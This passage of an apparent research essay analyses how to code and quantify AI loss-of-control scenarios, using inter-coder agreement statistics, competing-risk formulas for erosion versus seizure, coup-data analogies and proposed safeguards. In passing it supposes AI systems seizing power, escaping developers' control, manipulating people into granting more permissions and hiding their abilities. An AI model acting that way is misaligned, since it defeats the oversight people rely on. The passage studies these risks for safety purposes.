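A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The conflict-of-interest label had a kappa of 0.17 despite 97 percent raw agreement. The label for interventions by courts and law enforcement had the same raw agreement but a kappa of 0.91, because the annotators applied it often and usually to the same records.

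Suppose the second coder labels the four disputed erosions "no loss" and agrees with the first coder on the rest of the 100 futures. Raw agreement is 96 percent, and kappa for the full set of five labels is 0.87. The first coder uses the erosion label 8 times and the second uses it 4 times. Chance agreement on that label alone is therefore 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.96, or about 0.886, and kappa is only 0.65.

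Researchers often use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two coders and missing codes. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which a value above 0.8 is strong and one between 0.67 and 0.8 is tentative. For the erosion label, alpha is also about 0.65, just below the tentative range. A study should report a score for each field separately, because a single score for the whole sheet could look reliable even if the erosion codes were not.

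Agreement should also be measured before coders discuss their differences, since people who have talked a case through will naturally agree about it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) did this for a random sample of 150 of its 1,331 AI incidents, each coded more than once. Agreement on how the AI system had failed fell below 0.8, so the paper treated every finding that relied on those codes as provisional. Findings that rely on the consent and recoverability fields should probably be treated the same way at first.

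Coders sometimes disagree about degree rather than category. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* compared four AI models that scored the power of the state and of society in different countries. The models agreed poorly on how the strength of American society had changed (alpha of 0.47), but all four put the United States in the same broad category. Similarly, two coders might agree that a parliament is losing control of its budget and disagree only about how much it has lost. Recording actual control on a scale as well as by category would show which kind of disagreement they have.

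More coders would help with fields that depend heavily on judgement. According to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), V-Dem's codes for democracy draw on a median of six experts each, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how the experts use the scale. Such an adjustment would be useful for recoverability, because one coder may call "costly" what another calls "impossible". But *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* reports that coders disagree more about less democratic countries, and coders of AI scenarios might likewise disagree most about the gradual cases.

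High agreement can also come from shared bias in the sources. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, point out that many coup datasets start from earlier lists and rely on the same international newspapers. Powell and Thyne had checked their own data for regional bias and found nothing alarming, but the essay, which Powell co-wrote, says this result could mean only that old and new datasets share the same bias. Two coders who read the same account of an AI scenario have the same problem. If its author calls the outcome a takeover, both may copy the label, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the coding sheet is reliable.

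### Competing risks

The 100 futures show how each story ends but not what happens over time. If erosion removes human control first, no human control is left to seize, so erosion and seizure are competing risks.

Let h₁ be the yearly hazard of a seizure and h₂ the yearly hazard of a completed erosion, both constant. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the formula for the chance that the first of these events happens within t years, before the other:

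h₁/(h₁ + h₂) × (1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t))

The first part is the share of events that are seizures, and the second is the chance that either event happens in that time. With annual hazards of 1 percent for seizure and 3 percent for erosion, the chance of either within 30 years is about 70 percent. A quarter of those events are seizures, so the chance of a seizure is about 17 percent. Without erosion, it would be 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26 percent.

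| Yearly hazard of completed erosion | Seizure first | Erosion first | Neither within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17% | 52% | 30% |
| 1.5% | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| 0% | 26% | 0% | 74% |

The yearly hazard of a seizure is 1 percent in every row. Halving the hazard of erosion makes people much safer overall but raises the expected number of seizures, because human control lasts longer and so is exposed to seizure for more years. Someone who counted only seizures could conclude that the policy against erosion had backfired.

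Koller and colleagues describe the same effect in an imaginary medical trial, where one treatment halves the hazard of death from the disease of interest and doesn't affect other causes of death. More patients then die of those other causes because they live long enough to do so. Researchers often overlook such effects. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 clinical studies in leading journals and found problems with competing risks in 35.

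The 26 percent describes a world without erosion, and it holds only if removing erosion leaves the hazard of a seizure unchanged. Koller and colleagues explain that observed data cannot show what such a world would be like, because that depends on how the competing risk is removed. If a new drug prevented deaths from lung cancer, deaths from heart disease might continue at the same rate, but if people stopped smoking, both would fall. Similarly, a government could prevent erosion by keeping AI out of its ministries and army, which would also make a seizure less likely. It could instead train officials to supervise AI more closely, which might leave that hazard unchanged.

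The formula works for any two constant hazards, but the comparison with a world without erosion assumes that removing one hazard leaves the other unchanged. That seems doubtful here. A government that has partly forgotten how to run its army is probably easier to overthrow, so even partial erosion may raise the hazard of a seizure. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption of independence "untestable and unjustifiable". Goemans tested regular and irregular exits and reported that the two were independent, but those tests check whether a statistical model's comparison of two outcomes changes when a third is left out. They cannot show when a leader who fell in a coup would otherwise have lost an election.

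### How far the comparison with leaders holds

Coders of leaders' exits can consult a country's constitution, its conventions and sometimes a court ruling, but humanity has no constitution that sets out what AI systems may decide. National laws, company policies and instructions to particular systems differ from place to place, and a company can rewrite its own policy the day before it gives an AI system more authority. The sheet's code for "no applicable rule" helps separate a transfer that followed the rules from one that no rule covered, but many of the most important cases may fall into the second group. The distinction between regular and irregular exits, which is so informative about leaders, could then be much less informative about AI.

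There are also no past cases of a permanent, worldwide loss of control, and a short period without one is weak evidence about the risk. Even if the risk were one in four every year, the chance of ten years passing without the event would be about 6 percent. This calculation assumes a constant risk, which is hard to defend while AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable.

Archigos covers thousands of spells in office because leaders who fall are replaced by others who can fall too. A permanent loss of control to AI would happen once, and there might be nobody left to code it. Unlike a new human ruler, AI systems also might not depend on the population.

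The motives for punishing deposed leaders may not apply to AI systems either. Goemans argues that coup leaders often exile, imprison or kill the person they depose to make it harder for that person to return to power. An AI system could conceivably have a similar reason to act against people, but the punishment of deposed leaders is not evidence that it would.

Historical base rates are more relevant to people using AI to seize a government, since people have seized governments many times without it. Even here, the rates are less certain than they look. One argument about AI-enabled coups, made in 2026, is that the rarity of coups in wealthy, stable democracies offers limited reassurance, because countries in the same period share technology and political ideas and so are not independent observations. If the 168 countries in Beger and colleagues' data were so closely linked that they carried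 only as much information as 20 independent ones, the margin of error around the base rate would be nearly three times as wide.

Forecasters can also disagree about which countries are comparable. Argentina was among the world's richest countries before its long series of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973. A forecaster has to decide whether to include the quasi-legal change of regime in France in 1958, the failed French putsch of 1961 and South Korea's attempted martial law in 2024. Leaving out countries because they later had coups relies on hindsight and makes coups look rarer than they were among countries that seemed stable at the time. A record from the 1970s may also be weak evidence about governments that can automate their armies.

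This seems to be a valid criticism of confidence in a very low rate, but it doesn't support any particular higher rate. A forecaster who rejects the historical record entirely has little else to start from.

The record also omits coups that leaders prevented. A ruler who suspects a plot may arrest the officers or buy them off, so the coup never happens. Ben Hammou and colleagues examined Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia and found that existing data were largely adequate for successful and failed coups but often missed plots and rumours. Records of AI incidents could have the same gap if developers quietly stop systems that are trying to escape their control.

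### How the definition directs attention to safeguards

A government that wants to reduce the 4 percent risk of AI seizure would probably start with the systems themselves. Stix and colleagues propose examining where people deploy a system, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. They recommend giving it only the permissions it needs for a task and preparing emergency plans in case it gets out of control. They also warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting more permissions. These measures suit a case like the grid failure. They might also help the parliament if someone reviewed the decision to let AI systems release money, but no permission would be excessive while the systems only drafted documents.

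If the definition includes seizures by people, it matters who commands the AI systems as well as whether the systems obey. Courts, legislators and journalists might need access to AI as capable as the executive's. If the definition includes erosion, it becomes more important to know what people can still do unaided. Chin and colleagues suggest considering what people want to keep doing as well as what AI might do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for research on how best to use the thinking that people still do better than AI models. It also repeats Kulveit and colleagues' call to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. This is difficult because the same system can do both.

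Counting irrevocable handovers as loss of control draws attention to the terms of a transfer. A law could require every transfer of authority to expire unless voters renew it, and require officials to show before each renewal that they could still do the work themselves. Such a law would directly address the referendum case and probably the parliament case, but it would do little about a system that was hiding its abilities.

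Some safeguards reduce one risk and increase another. Suppose a country requires all military AI systems to obey the head of state without exception. In the 100 futures, this might halve AI seizures from 4 to 2 but double seizures by people from 3 to 6. An official who counted only AI seizures would report that the risk had fallen from 4 to 2 percent, even though the total risk of a seizure by AI or people had risen from 7 to 8 percent.
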